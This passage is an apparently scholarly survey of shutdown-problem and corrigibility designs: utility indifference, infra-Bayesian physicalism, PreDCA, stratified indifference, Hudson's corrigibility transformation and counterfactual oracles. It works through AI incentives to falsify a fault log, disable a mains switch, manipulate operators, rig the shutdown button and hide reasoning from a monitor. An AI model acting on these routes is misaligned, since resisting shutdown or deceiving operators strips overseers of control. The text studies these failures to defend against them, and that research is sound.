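The laws of probability require the second equation. Kocurek compares this to describing a logician who doesn't accept that every statement is either true or false. The logician may give $A \vee \neg A$ a probability below 1, but a theorist can still describe those beliefs with ordinary probabilities.

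So an agent can suppose something impossible and still have probabilities that add up to 1. In the worked example, it has to reinterpret the table along with the output, so that within the supposition the second entry of "the table for $f$" is 0. It can then assign a single payoff to each case and average them. This answers Schwarz's objection about coherence, but it doesn't determine whether the deputy's table should change as well, so the payoff could still be 8 or 6.

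Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn which graphs to use by seeing which ones yield the most utility in typical situations. This is reasonable for an agent's own choices, since a bad graph leads to bad choices and the agent can notice the loss. It would be a mistake for the operator's decision, because the graph determines how much compensation the agent gets for being shut down, and designers don't want the agent to pick the graph that gives it the most compensation.

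Schwarz also worries about how far the supposition reaches. Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time, but a claim about what a function returns has no time or place. If $f(1)$ were 0, the operator would also have left the button alone last month, when the log also showed a fault. The machine might then have run for weeks with the fault and be wrecked by now, so the agent would assign her not pressing today the value of a wrecked machine. To prevent this, the designers would have to restrict the change to today, but then it would not be a change to $f$.

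Schwarz also asks whether the operator's function, if it returned 0 for a fault, would still return 0 for a clean log. If so, the agent gets 8 whether or not it falsifies the log. If the function were reversed, so that $f(0) = 1$, a clean log would make both people press, and the agent would get 4 by falsifying the log and 8 by leaving it alone. Either version keeps the agent from tampering in this case, but for different reasons, and supposing that $f(1) = 0$ gives no reason to prefer one version over the other.

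He doubts that the impossible supposition is needed. An agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain act. This supposition is possible, and it corresponds to the de dicto reading of "her decision function".

### Which programs the universe runs

The mathematician and alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, working with Alexander Appel, developed *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory in which an agent can leave the outputs of programs open and learn how the physical world depends on them. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains to Filan that the infra-Bayesian part replaces a single probability distribution with a set of distributions. The agent rates each action by its lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set.

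Kosoy illustrates this with a sequence of bits, one per day. Suppose an agent has good theories about the even days and none about the odd days. If it treats the odd days as fair coin tosses and they follow some other pattern, its errors there can also stop it from learning the truth about the even days. An agent whose set allows anything on the odd days avoids this problem. Economists call it *Knightian uncertainty* when one has no particular probability to assign. An embedded agent is bound to have some, since it is smaller than its world.

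The agent's hypotheses are physicalist in that each is a joint belief about the physical universe and the outputs of programs, described from outside instead of from the agent's own point of view. One hypothesis might be that whatever number appears on a certain screen is the output of a certain program. To suppose that a program returns 0, the agent keeps only the distributions that give probability zero to every other output.

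In the worked example, let $q$ be the probability that $f(1) = 1$, and suppose the agent has no idea what $q$ is. Its set then contains a distribution for every $q$ from 0 to 1. Under each distribution, both people press if $f(1) = 1$, for a payoff of 4, and neither presses if $f(1) = 0$, for a payoff of 8. Supposing that $f(1) = 0$ leaves only the distribution with $q = 0$, so the agent gets 8. This calculation doesn't divide by the probability of the supposition, so the result doesn't depend on that probability.

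The worst-case rule also gives an answer when the agent doesn't know whether the deputy uses the operator's rule. If the agent's set of distributions leaves the deputy's output open too, then after supposing $f(1) = 0$, the deputy presses under some of the remaining distributions and not under others. The worst of these gives 6. If the agent later learns that the deputy and the operator use the same rule, the figure rises to 8.

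The theory uses these suppositions to define what it means for the universe to run a program. The agent supposes each possible output and compares the resulting physical worlds. If they have nothing in common, the universe is certainly running the program. If they look the same, the agent has no evidence that it is. If they partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that the program is running.

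For example, suppose that on 30% of days the operator ignores her rule and tosses a coin, and that the agent considers only whether she presses. When the log shows a fault, she presses 85% of the time if $f(1) = 1$ and 15% of the time if $f(1) = 0$. The two distributions overlap by 15% on "press" and 15% on "not press", or 30% in total. The universe runs $f$ on input 1 with probability 70%, which is how often she follows her rule.

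An agent uses the same test to locate itself in the universe. In an example from the interview, it wonders whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. Its program takes "red room" as input and returns either "lift the left hand" or "lift the right hand". If, under the hypothesis, the physical universe would look different depending on which output the program returned, then the universe is running the program with that input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room.

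This test depends on the agent's hypotheses allowing more than one output. In Kosoy's example, the test always finds that the universe is running $2 + 2$, because there is no second output to compare with. The same happens with $f(1)$ if the agent's hypotheses already include the fact that $f(1) = 1$. No distribution in the set has $f(1) = 0$, so none remain when the agent supposes that it does. The universe then counts as running $f$ on that input even if the operator has never existed.

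An agent that has simulated the operator completely would therefore seem unable to ask what would have happened had she decided otherwise. Kosoy's agents partly avoid this problem by choosing a policy before they observe anything. The policy specifies what the agent will do for each thing it might see, including each result that its simulation of the operator might display. When the agent chooses the policy, $f(1)$ is still open, and the question has an answer even if the simulation later displays 1.

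The designers then have to decide how little the agent should know at the start. The operator's rule is so simple that an agent that starts out knowing it and basic arithmetic already knows $f(1)$. To leave $f(1)$ open, the agent's starting hypotheses have to allow for simple sums coming out wrong. Soares and Fallenstein disliked inducing uncertainty about an agent's own actions, and uncertainty about simple arithmetic goes much further. But only the starting hypotheses need this uncertainty, so the agent doesn't have to forget what it has since computed.

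The test also doesn't identify who is running the program. If the operator is on holiday and the agent simulates her, the universe still runs $f$, because the result on the agent's computer depends on it. The number of copies doesn't matter in Kosoy's theory either. Kosoy and Filan discuss two identical servers in separate rooms, the same servers side by side, and a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. Kosoy sees no clear point at which two copies become one, so the theory represents only whether a program runs with a given input. The operator and the deputy therefore don't count as two things that an agent could change separately, unless its hypotheses include another program on which they differ.

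### Finding the user

In Kosoy's alignment proposal, *PreDCA* (precursor detection, classification and assistance), the AI uses this theory to work out whom it should serve. Nobody tells the AI who its user is, and the user has no channel for giving it instructions or rewards.

The AI first looks for programs that the universe runs and that behave like agents. For a program $G$ and a utility function $U$, it considers how likely a policy $\pi$, drawn at random, is to do at least as well as the policy $G$ follows:

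$$g(G \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi}\big[\,U(\pi) \ge U(G)\,\big].$$

The harder $G$ is to match, the higher the score. The AI then subtracts the length of the shortest description of $U$. Without this penalty, any object would count as a highly intelligent agent whose goal is to do exactly what it does.

The operator's rule is one of four possible functions from the log to whether she presses the button. If her goal is to stop the machine exactly when it is faulty, only her own rule achieves it, so a random rule does as well with probability $\tfrac14$ and the score is 2. If her goal is only to stop a faulty machine, always pressing would do equally well, so the probability is $\tfrac12$ and the score is 1. The AI will attribute the first goal to her unless that goal takes over one bit more to describe than the second.

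The AI next searches for *precursors*, agents that could have prevented it from existing by following a different policy. These include the person who switched it on, a cat that could have chewed through the power cable, and perhaps a distant civilisation that could have invaded. To narrow these down, the AI might require that a precursor be able to affect it very quickly, as somebody in the same room can, or that the precursor fit a rough model of human thinking. Finally, the AI infers what its user wanted from what she did before the AI existed, and acts on that.

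To detect a precursor, the agent must suppose that a person's decision function had a different output. Suppose the operator switched the agent on because she was following a checklist, and the agent can compute that she would. It must still work out what would have happened if her function had returned "leave it off", which is possible only if its hypotheses leave that output open. If the deputy applies the same checklist to the same facts, the supposition changes his decision too. The function then counts as a precursor, but that alone doesn't determine which of the two people the agent should serve. Real people differ in far more than one rule, so a full model of each would usually distinguish them.

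PreDCA removes one reason to manipulate the operator, because nothing the AI does to her now can change what she wanted before it existed. For the same reason, her shutdown button has no special authority. If the AI's behaviour provokes her to press it, the AI will stop only if stopping serves the wishes it attributes to her earlier self. Armstrong and O'Rourke's policy counterfactual shares this weakness. The AI must also reconstruct her past from surviving traces, which somebody could erase or forge. Defenders reply that a sufficiently capable AI would detect this, since the tampering would leave traces too.

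In the original version of infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent could establish that a program was running but never that it wasn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal it. This led to a *monotonicity principle*, under which running more programs in the universe could never lower an agent's payoff. An agent that cared only about its own experiences therefore had to treat the end of those experiences as the worst possible outcome, so it could at best be indifferent to being shut down and could never prefer it.

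A 2025 version drops this requirement. It starts from the beliefs about running programs that commit the agent to as few running programs as possible while still fitting a physical hypothesis. The agent can then conclude that a program isn't running, and the agent's designers can make shutdown better for it than carrying on.

The new version still requires the agent to leave the output open. In a world with only one possible physical state, nothing could depend on $f$. An agent that leaves $f(1)$ open concludes that the universe isn't running $f$ on that input. If someone adds $f(1) = 1$ to the agent's hypotheses, it concludes that the universe is running $f$ on that input, though nothing physical has changed.

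## Putting a chance event in place of the decision

Supposing a different output for $f$ works only while the agent's hypotheses allow that output. A random physical event remains uncertain however much the agent knows about the operator. For example, a device triggered by radioactive decay could stop her button from going down once in a million presses. The agent could then be certain that she will decide to press the button without being certain that it will go down. Armstrong recommended an event like this for his correction, partly because earlier events don't change its probability.

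In the worked example, the agent has read the log and knows that the operator will press the button. The worlds where the button goes down and those where it stays up now share their whole history, including the fault, the log and her decision, so Armstrong's grouping by history works without dividing by zero. If the button stays up, she notices and cuts the power, so $U(E_0)$ is 3 and the correction is $-1$. A device that triggers once in a billion presses would give the same figures, because its rarity cancels out of the average.

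### The infinite improbability drive

The agent must also be unable to influence the chance event. Arbital's entry on utility indifference shows why with an AI that uses fixed weights and no chance event. The AI gives a weight of 75% to its normal utility if nobody presses the button and 25% to its shutdown utility if somebody does, whatever the real probabilities are. It therefore seems to gain nothing by changing the chance of a press.

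Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The AI takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. If the button isn't pressed, the asteroid has missed, so the case given 75% weight in the calculation no longer includes an impact. The AI then acts as if its commitment had cut the risk from 99% to 25%. Similarly, it could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

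This problem is called the *infinite improbability drive*, and Armstrong and O'Rourke credit Benja Fallenstein with discovering it. In *Corrigibility*, an agent builds an arm that presses the button if a coin lands tails. This is a small version of the problem, because the agent acts as if it could make the coin land heads.

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered replacing the fixed weight with the real probability of a press, and looking for a plan that produces the probability it assumes. According to Arbital's entry, there may be no such plan. If the AI assumes a 10% chance of a press, it commits to pressing if the asteroid hits, which makes the real chance 99%. If it assumes 99%, it does better to commit to pressing if the asteroid misses, which makes the real chance 1%, and at 1% it switches back to pressing if the asteroid hits.

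Using radioactive decay as the chance event stops the drive, because the agent can't make the device trigger only when its ticket wins. If the agent could tamper with the device, the drive would return. The agent would make sure somebody pressed the button, set the device to hold the button up only if the ticket won, and plan as if winning were certain.

### A three-sided die

Jessica Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* uses a chance event in both directions. An invisible mechanism rolls a three-sided die, $X$. With a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ it comes up "block", and the button stays up whatever anyone does. With the same probability it comes up "force", and the button goes down by itself. Otherwise it comes up blank and the button works normally. The agent sees the button but not the die. With $U_N$ for its normal utility and $U_S$ for its shutdown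 utility, it maximises

$$U = q\,[X = \text{block}]\,U_N + (1-q)\,[X = \text{force}]\,U_S,$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not, and $q$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The agent gets nothing when the die comes up blank, which is nearly always. The objective is roughly that of causal indifference, with a physical mechanism doing the work of the intervention.

Until the button's state is settled, the agent maximises a weighted average of $U_N$ and $U_S$. It gathers resources, which are useful either way, and puts off important decisions until it knows which function it will maximise. If the button then goes down, the die can't have come up "block", so only $U_S$ still counts. If the button stays up, only $U_N$ does. The agent has no reason to push the button or to stop anyone else from pushing it, because pushing makes no difference when the die lands on either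 of the two sides that count. Each of those sides has probability $\varepsilon$ even if the agent can compute exactly what the operator will do.

Taylor still considers the design a failure, for two reasons. The first is that the agent makes bad bets. It cares only about worlds where the mechanism sets the button, so it acts as if the button had nothing to do with what people want. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the operator is about to press, and someone offers a ticket that pays 10 if the button stays up. The ticket is worth a hundred-thousandth, but with $q = \tfrac12$, and if both utility functions value money equally, the agent will pay up to 5 for it.

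Replacing the die with something more sophisticated may not solve this problem. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that two reasonable conditions conflict. *Sane pure bets* requires the agent to prefer the action with the higher expected payoff when two actions make an event equally likely. *Weak indifference* requires the agent to prefer one action to another if its expected payoff is higher both when the event happens and when it doesn't. An agent that violates weak indifference will give up expected payoff just to change the event's probability.

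In the proof's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent can bet on the winner but should be indifferent to who wins. A courier has to deliver the bet to one of the countries. He is such an eloquent pacifist that whichever country he visits has only a 10% chance of winning, and he charges 0.1 to carry a bet against that country.

| Courier visits | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Expected payoff |
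|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

By sane pure bets, the agent prefers the second row to the first, since the courier visits the same country in both. By weak indifference, it prefers the third row to the second, because the third pays 0.1 more whoever wins. By the same two steps, it prefers the fourth row to the third and the first to the fourth, so its preferences form a cycle. The proof constructs a similar case for any utility function that doesn't value all outcomes equally.

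A commenter on the proof thought that designers should give up the condition of sane pure bets. Suppose an AI wants to make people more intelligent and can either run careful studies or release a virus that also rewrites people's values so that they never want to shut it down. Neither plan carries any real risk of shutdown, and the virus works sooner, so the condition favours the virus. The example doesn't make the losing tickets any better, but it does suggest that the harms of requiring good behaviour on bets could outweigh the benefits.

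The other failure, which Taylor credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with noticing, is that the agent prepares for resistance. If people try to press the button and it stays up, they will try to stop the agent some other way, for example with bombs. The agent cares about exactly those worlds, so it has a reason to interfere with the bombs beforehand, perhaps by manipulating the people who would use them.

In the worked example, the mains switch takes the place of the bombs. On the "block" side, the operator uses the switch and the agent gets 3. If the agent has already disabled the switch, the agent keeps running with its fault while the second site stops, and it gets 6. With $q = \tfrac12$, the agent would give up as much as 1.5 on each side to disable the switch. All of this tampering also happens in the ordinary world, where the die almost certainly comes up blank and the operator may one day need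 the switch.

One could ask people not to resist when the button fails, but Taylor calls this brittle and unrealistic. Taylor attributes both problems to the agent's disregard for the blank side, which has almost all the probability. Taylor would prefer a method that doesn't use this kind of counterfactual, but isn't sure one exists.

### Events that the agent can't make less likely

Unlike the policy counterfactual, the *causal counterfactual* of Armstrong and O'Rourke responds to the real press. It uses two unriggable events as stand-ins, $Y_1$ for the button going down and $Y_0$ for the button staying up. Let $X$ now be the event that the button goes down, $h$ the agent's history so far, and $I^\pi_X(h)$ the probability of $X$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from then on. The stand-ins have to satisfy

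$$I_{Y_1}(h) \le \min_\pi I^\pi_X(h), \qquad I_{Y_0}(h) \le \min_\pi I^\pi_{\neg X}(h),$$

and at least one of them must have a positive probability. $Y_1$ therefore can't be more likely than a press would be if the agent did everything it could to prevent one. The agent maximises

$$I_{Y_1} R^S + I_{Y_0} R^N,$$

with $R^S$ and $R^N$ again the shutdown reward and the normal reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent then maximises $R^S$ if a press is certain under every policy, and $R^N$ if no press is certain under every policy. In the first case, the smallest possible probability of no press is 0, so $I_{Y_0}$ is 0 and only $I_{Y_1} R^S$ is left. The agent can't influence $Y_1$, and the definition makes $Y_1$ independent of $R^S$, so maximising the product is the same as maximising $R^S$. The same argument with the roles exchanged proves the second case.

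In their example, rare quantum events press the button or block it, much like Taylor's die. They admit that if the human wants to press the button, the agent will spend half its effort preparing for a world where the button fails. They call this a slight flaw, whereas Taylor calls it "quite bad". Taylor's description is more accurate if the agent's preparations include disabling the mains switch. Also, if a chance event blocks the button and the operator cuts the power, the agent's normal reward is lower, which violates the independence that the proof requires.

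The theorem concerns what is certain. If an agent has a complete deterministic model, each policy in that model leads to a press with probability 0 or 1, so the definition leaves three cases.

Suppose first that the operator will press no matter what the agent does. Then $I_{Y_0}$ is 0, and by the theorem the agent maximises $R^S$ as soon as this is settled, even if she has not yet pressed. If she reads the log in the morning but always presses at the end of her shift, the agent stops working that morning. The normal reward has no weight for the rest of the shift, although the designers presumably wanted the agent to keep working until she pressed.

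If she won't press whatever the agent does, all the weight falls on $R^N$, and the agent works normally.

In the remaining case, the agent can bring about either decision. The operator presses if the agent leaves the log alone and doesn't if it falsifies the log. The minimum probability of a press is therefore 0, and so is the minimum probability of no press. Both $I_{Y_1}$ and $I_{Y_0}$ have to be 0, which the definition rules out, so no causal counterfactual exists. This holds even if the agent would never want to falsify the log, because each minimum is taken over every policy it could follow.

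### A hidden check

Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert robot faces the same difficulty. It can give or refuse a wristband, so on its own it could make either outcome certain. But 1% of the time a human checks the visitor's identification. If the human checks an adult, the adult has a wristband at the bar whatever the robot did, and if the human checks a minor, the minor doesn't. These two events can serve as $Y_1$ and $Y_0$. Two thirds of visitors who look old enough are adults, so for such a visitor the events have probabilities $\tfrac{2}{300}$ and $\tfrac{1}{300}$.

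The robot now gains 1 for serving a drink if a human checked the visitor and found an adult, and loses 1 if the human found a minor. Serving an unchecked visitor doesn't affect its reward. At the door, the robot can't change who is an adult, so it gains nothing from extra wristbands and just tries to avoid corrections. At the bar, it serves a visitor who has a wristband, because if the human checked them, they are an adult. It refuses a visitor without one, because if the human checked them, they are a minor. The robot thus relies on the actual wristband, which people can give or take away, and still has no reason to manipulate who gets one.

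The same check allows a method that Armstrong and O'Rourke call *effective disbelief*. Suppose an agent's winnings and losses count only if a coin lands tails. It will bet everything on tails at any odds, like somebody who thinks heads is impossible, even though it knows the real odds. In general, to make an agent with reward $R$ act as if an unriggable event $Z$ could never happen, designers can give it

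$$R' = I_Z\,c + (1 - I_Z)\,R$$

for any constant $c$. The constant doesn't matter because the agent can't change the probability of $Z$.

For the robot, let $Z$ be the event that no human checks. The robot then acts as if a human will check every visitor, in which case handing out false wristbands would only bring it penalties. It also doesn't start asking everyone for identification, because it always loses 1 by asking, which counts for $\tfrac{1}{100}$ after the change, while it loses $\tfrac{1}{300}$ in expectation by trusting a visitor's looks.

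Taylor's die is also a case of effective disbelief. The reward is always zero when the die comes up blank, so the agent acts as if the die never comes up blank. It therefore pays 5 for a nearly worthless ticket, making the same kind of bet as the agent that ignores heads.

To copy the wristband check in the worked example, the designers could send an inspector on 1% of days to examine the machine and set the operator's button according to what she finds. If the agent hasn't read the log and thinks a fault is as likely as not, the probability that the inspector puts the button down is 0.5%, and so is the probability that she holds it up. The agent can't change either probability by falsifying the log, so a causal counterfactual exists.

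But this check works only if the agent doesn't know whether there is a fault. Once it knows that there is one, it also knows what the inspector would do, and $I_{Y_0}$ falls to 0. If it falsifies the log and the button stays up, it can infer that the inspector never came, so $I_{Y_1}$ is 0 as well. The robot avoids this because it doesn't know its visitors' ages. For an agent that knows everything about the machine, the result of the check has to be random too. The inspector could toss a coin and set the button accordingly, which would make the design the same as Taylor's die.

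### What happens to the button and what the operator decides

When the die comes up "block", the operator has still read the log, computed $f(1) = 1$ and decided to press, and only the button is different. The agent gets 3, which is the answer to "what would have happened had the signal been altered?" and matches the figure from overwriting the button. After the agent disables the mains switch, the answer becomes 6, the same figure as from overwriting her decision. This match is a coincidence, because here she has still decided to press but can't enforce her decision.

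In the exchange *Does the AI think the humans could be mistaken about this variable?*, in the discussion of *Stop button*, the human's wish is the thing that varies. The AI can then believe that people might press the button by mistake, for example by falling on it, but not that they might mistakenly want to press it. This distinction is lost when a die is attached to the button, because the die replaces both accidental presses and considered decisions.

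The designers could put the chance event before the operator's decision. Suppose radioactive decay makes the log show no fault once in a million readings. In those cases the operator really does decide not to press, as does the deputy, and the agent gets 8. This answers what would have happened had the log been wrong, and a false reading causes the operator's decision.

The designers could instead give the operator a die and ask her to leave the button alone when it shows one rare number. She would then sometimes leave the button alone although she knew about the fault, the deputy would press, and the agent would get 6. This comes closest to the decision the designers are asking about, but she would be following the die, and would press if she thought about the fault. The agent would also regain a way to interfere that a quantum device doesn't allow, because it could change the probability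 of the event by persuading her to ignore the die. Designers would also have to accept that she occasionally lets a faulty machine run.

Replacing the decision with a chance event works fully when the designers want to know about the event itself. One example is a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that is rewarded only when a rare chance event prevents anyone from reading its answer.

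Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, avoids both the chance event and the other decision by varying something the agent does. Each action has two parts, a base action $a$ and a choice to accept or refuse *updates*, which are changes to the agent's goal, including shutdown. The agent can refuse at no cost. Let $Q(s, a_0)$ be the total reward it expects under its original goal if it takes the base action in state $s$ and refuses. Its new reward, which it pursues only one step at a time, is

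$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta\,[i = 1],$$

where $i = 1$ means that it accepts updates and $\delta$ is a small bonus. The agent scores every action as if it would refuse, and then gets slightly more for accepting.

In Hudson's example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target, and one tile on its path may trigger a request to shut down. A button elsewhere turns the requests off. With its original goal, the agent does best by going straight to the target and refusing any request. If it is banned from refusing, it detours to the button. Under the new reward, the detour wastes time and refusing loses the bonus, so the agent goes straight to the target and accepts requests. Hudson also tested the idea on language models by changing only their prompts, and the models disguised their reasoning much less often to escape a monitor that could shut them down.

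This method needs no value for a decision the operator doesn't make, because she presses the button as predicted and the agent supposes that it refuses. In the worked example, refusing is worth 6 if she watches only the button. But falsifying the log is worth 8, because the deputy then doesn't press either, and the agent has no way to refuse on behalf of the second site. The agent would therefore still deceive both the deputy and the operator. The calculation also has to assume that refusing has no consequences. If the agent expects people to attack a machine that refuses, it has Taylor's reason to disarm them first. Hudson gives a related warning that the new reward doesn't discourage the agent from preventing updates when doing so has no downside for it, so designers have to make sure that every way of preventing them has one.

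### Stratified indifference

In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Armstrong (2017) objects that chance events make an AI indifferent between a world where people change its utility function and a world where they try and fail. In the second world, people try again, attempt to shut the AI down, and panic because something extremely unlikely has happened. Armstrong instead wants the AI to be indifferent between people choosing one utility function, $u$, and people choosing another, $v$.

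He starts from a default action, $\varnothing$, in which the AI does nothing. The AI sorts the possible worlds by what people would have chosen if it had done nothing, and scores each world by that choice, even if they end up choosing differently. With $I_u = 1$ when people choose $u$ and $I_v = 1$ when they choose $v$, the *stratified* value of an action $a$ is

$$E_s(a) = P(I_u = 1 \mid \varnothing)\,E_{\varnothing,u}(u \mid a) + P(I_v = 1 \mid \varnothing)\,E_{\varnothing,v}(v \mid a).$$

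To compute the expectation $E_{\varnothing,u}$, we take the worlds where people would have chosen $u$, keep everything in them that the AI's action doesn't affect, and work out the consequences of $a$.

Armstrong tests this against the improbability drive. An AI holds a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning, and people are equally likely to choose $u$ or $v$. If the ticket loses, $u$ is worth 0 and $v$ is worth 0.5. If it wins, the AI can use the money to raise whichever utility it is then maximising to 1. The AI can also force people to choose $u$ if the ticket wins and $v$ if it loses.

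| How the AI scores its options | Does nothing | Ties the choice to the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation makes $v$ worth as much as $u$ | 0.1 | 1 |
| Each choice always counts for half | 0.325 | 0.75 |
| Stratified | 0.325 | 0.3 |

Under the first two rules the AI manipulates people, because they then choose $u$ only when the ticket has won. The AI does not manipulate people under the stratified rule. Worlds where people would have chosen $u$ still include the losing tickets, so $u$ is still worth 0.1 there. In worlds where they would have chosen $v$, manipulation makes the AI spend the money on $u$ when the ticket wins, so the value of $v$ drops from 0.55 to 0.5.

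Armstrong's *Simplified explanation of stratification* compares the choice to a note on which people have written the AI's true utility function. The AI will read the note in an hour. An ordinary AI would overwrite it with whichever function is easier to maximise. A stratified AI cares about what the note would have contained if the AI had done nothing. Overwriting the note therefore gains nothing and may even do harm, because the AI's future self would read the new note and pursue the wrong function.

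For the shutdown agent, the note is the operator's decision. If the agent does nothing, the log shows a fault and she presses the button, so the shutdown utility has a weight of 1 and the normal utility a weight of 0. The expectation with zero weight is undefined because it covers worlds with a fault where she doesn't press, and a programmer would have to make the agent skip that term. The method then needs only the decision she actually makes, like the policy counterfactual. It concerns her choice rather than the button, but it doesn't cover the choice she doesn't make.

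It also shares the policy counterfactual's weakness. In comments on Armstrong's proposal, Taylor pointed out that people would hardly ever shut down an AI that did nothing, so the weight on shutdown would be close to zero. Taylor imagined that people are either patient or impatient, and that only impatient people shut down an idle AI. A stratified AI tries to find out which kind it is dealing with, and shuts down if they are impatient. It may ignore patient people who press the button because it has done something alarming. Armstrong agreed with this description.

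Armstrong would like people to be able to change their minds because of what they learn from the AI, but not because it manipulates them, and he doubts that a causal graph alone can separate the two. One commenter suggested counting the AI's influence as teaching if it helps people reach a belief sooner than they would have without it. After talking to Armstrong, the commenter noted that Armstrong also had in mind cases where people reach a different and better belief, which this test would count as manipulation.

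In *The non indifferent behaviour of stratified indifference*, Armstrong describes a case where the AI acts as though it had waited until people's choice was clear and then maximised the utility they chose, even if they hadn't officially chosen yet. He finds this sensible but hard to reconcile with indifference. An agent that can compute $f$ can work out the choice as soon as it reads the log, so it begins to shut down before the operator does anything, as it does under the causal counterfactual when it is certain that she will press the button.

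The default action $\varnothing$ raises the same difficulty about the agent. If the agent can also compute what it will do, "had I done nothing" may be as impossible in its model as "had she not pressed". Armstrong suggests that $\varnothing$ could then be an outside event that would have stopped anyone from switching the agent on, rather than one of the agent's actions.

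## Counterfactual oracles and the unread answer

In AI safety, an *oracle* is a system that only answers questions. It can still change the world, because people act on its answers. If a trusted oracle forecasts that a company will fail, investors may pull out and cause the failure. An oracle rewarded for accuracy therefore has an incentive to give answers that make themselves true. A very capable one might write an answer that persuades its readers to release it.

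In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed the *counterfactual oracle* to remove both incentives. It earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads.

### A reward for unread answers

Let $F$ be the quantity people ask about, such as a company's profit, and let $o$ be the oracle's answer. Let $E$ be the *erasure event*, with $I_E = 1$ if it happens and 0 if not. The procedure has three steps:

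1. The oracle gives its answer to a sealed system, and a random draw determines whether $E$ happens.
2. If $E$ doesn't happen, the designers switch the oracle off with a reward of 0. Only then do they read the answer.
3. If $E$ happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of $F$, compares it with $o$ and pays the oracle a score $S(F, o)$.

The reward is therefore

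$$R = I_E\, S(F, o).$$

$S$ has to be a *proper scoring rule*, which means that the expected score is highest when $o$ equals the expected value of $F$. Armstrong and O'Rourke build such rules from any strictly convex, differentiable function $g$:

$$S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F - o)\,g'(o).$$

With $g(o) = o^2$, this is the squared-error penalty $-(F - o)^2$ plus a term $F^2$ that an unread answer can't affect. If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 has a penalty of 4 either way, while an answer of 8 has an average penalty of 8.

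The draw doesn't depend on the answer, so the expected reward is

$$P(E)\;\mathbb{E}[S(F, o) \mid E].$$

The factor $P(E)$ makes every reward smaller but doesn't change which answer is best. That answer is $o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ if nobody reads the answer. An unread answer can't influence $F$, so the oracle has no self-confirming answers. A message that persuades people to release the oracle gets no reward, because they read it only after the reward is fixed at 0.

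This argument assumes that the oracle cares only about its reward for the current question and can't tamper with the scoring system. The scoring system also limits what people can ask. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, the answer can be scored only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure.

### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people did see it, the forecast partly confirmed itself. A company that would have made $p$ then made

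$$0.7p + 0.6o.$$

For example, a company that would have made 6, with a forecast of 6, made $4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8$.

The network learned only from episodes with an erasure, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on the forecasts that people read stayed above zero, because even a perfectly trained network forecasts $p$ when the profit will be $1.3p$. This gives an average squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies.

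An oracle scored on the answers people read would aim for a forecast that is still right after they react to it. That requires $o = 0.7p + 0.6o$, so $o = 1.75p$, or 10.5 for the company that would have made 6. This market has only one such forecast for each company. Where there are several, the oracle could choose among them, and its choice would help determine what happens.

Whether 6 is a better answer than 10.5 depends on why people ask. An investor who wants to know the actual profit gets a figure 1.8 too low. But Holtman points out that when people ask about future risks, they want forecasts that prove false because somebody acts on them. A town that asks how bad a flood will be needs to know what would happen without the warning.

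### When the oracle can predict the erasure

Suppose that there is no random draw. The operator decides whether to read the answer, and the oracle can compute that she will. Then $I_E = 0$, and

$$R = 0 \times S(F, o) = 0$$

for every answer. Forecasts of 6, 10.5 and a million all earn the same, so the oracle has no reason to be accurate. If it can compute that she won't read the answer, it has every reason to be accurate, but then the answer is no use to her.

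The same happens with a pseudorandom number. A formula produces it from a starting value called a seed, so an oracle that knows both can compute the number and work out from it whether an erasure will happen.

Under utility indifference, the same knowledge makes a term undefined, because the agent has to calculate what it would have received under the other decision. The oracle doesn't calculate anything about the other decision. The expression $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$ is undefined here too, but it is only the designers' description of the best answer. The reward formula multiplies by zero instead of dividing by it. This failure is easier to miss because the program keeps running and giving answers, whereas dividing by zero usually stops a program with an error.

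With a random draw, the problem arises only when the probability of erasure is exactly zero. If an erasure happens once in 1,000 questions, answering 8 instead of 6 lowers the oracle's average score by 0.004. At one in a billion the difference is tiny, but 6 is still the best answer.

Letting the operator decide whether to read the forecast can distort it even when the oracle is not certain what she will decide. Suppose she reads every forecast unless the company goes bankrupt before she opens it. Then the answer stays unread only when the profit is 0, so $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E) = 0$ and the oracle forecasts 0 for healthy companies too. When she reads this forecast for the company that would have made 6, investors react and it makes 4.2. This happens because her reasons for not reading are evidence about the profit, which a random draw would not be.

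Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a similar scheme for machine learning. People label a random subset of cases, each selected only after the system has dealt with it, and train the system on them. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* equates erasure with this selection. It quotes Christiano's condition that the learner be unable to predict the selection, since otherwise good behaviour on the training cases does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest. If every erasure fell on a Sunday and the network's input included the date, the network could learn to forecast well on Sundays, and nothing would correct its forecasts on other days.

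The network in the experiment received only the company's identity as input, so it would have learned the same forecasts from a predictable draw. An oracle that plans its answers to earn reward can use anything it can compute, so the draw must be physically random, like the quantum measurement that Armstrong recommended for utility indifference.

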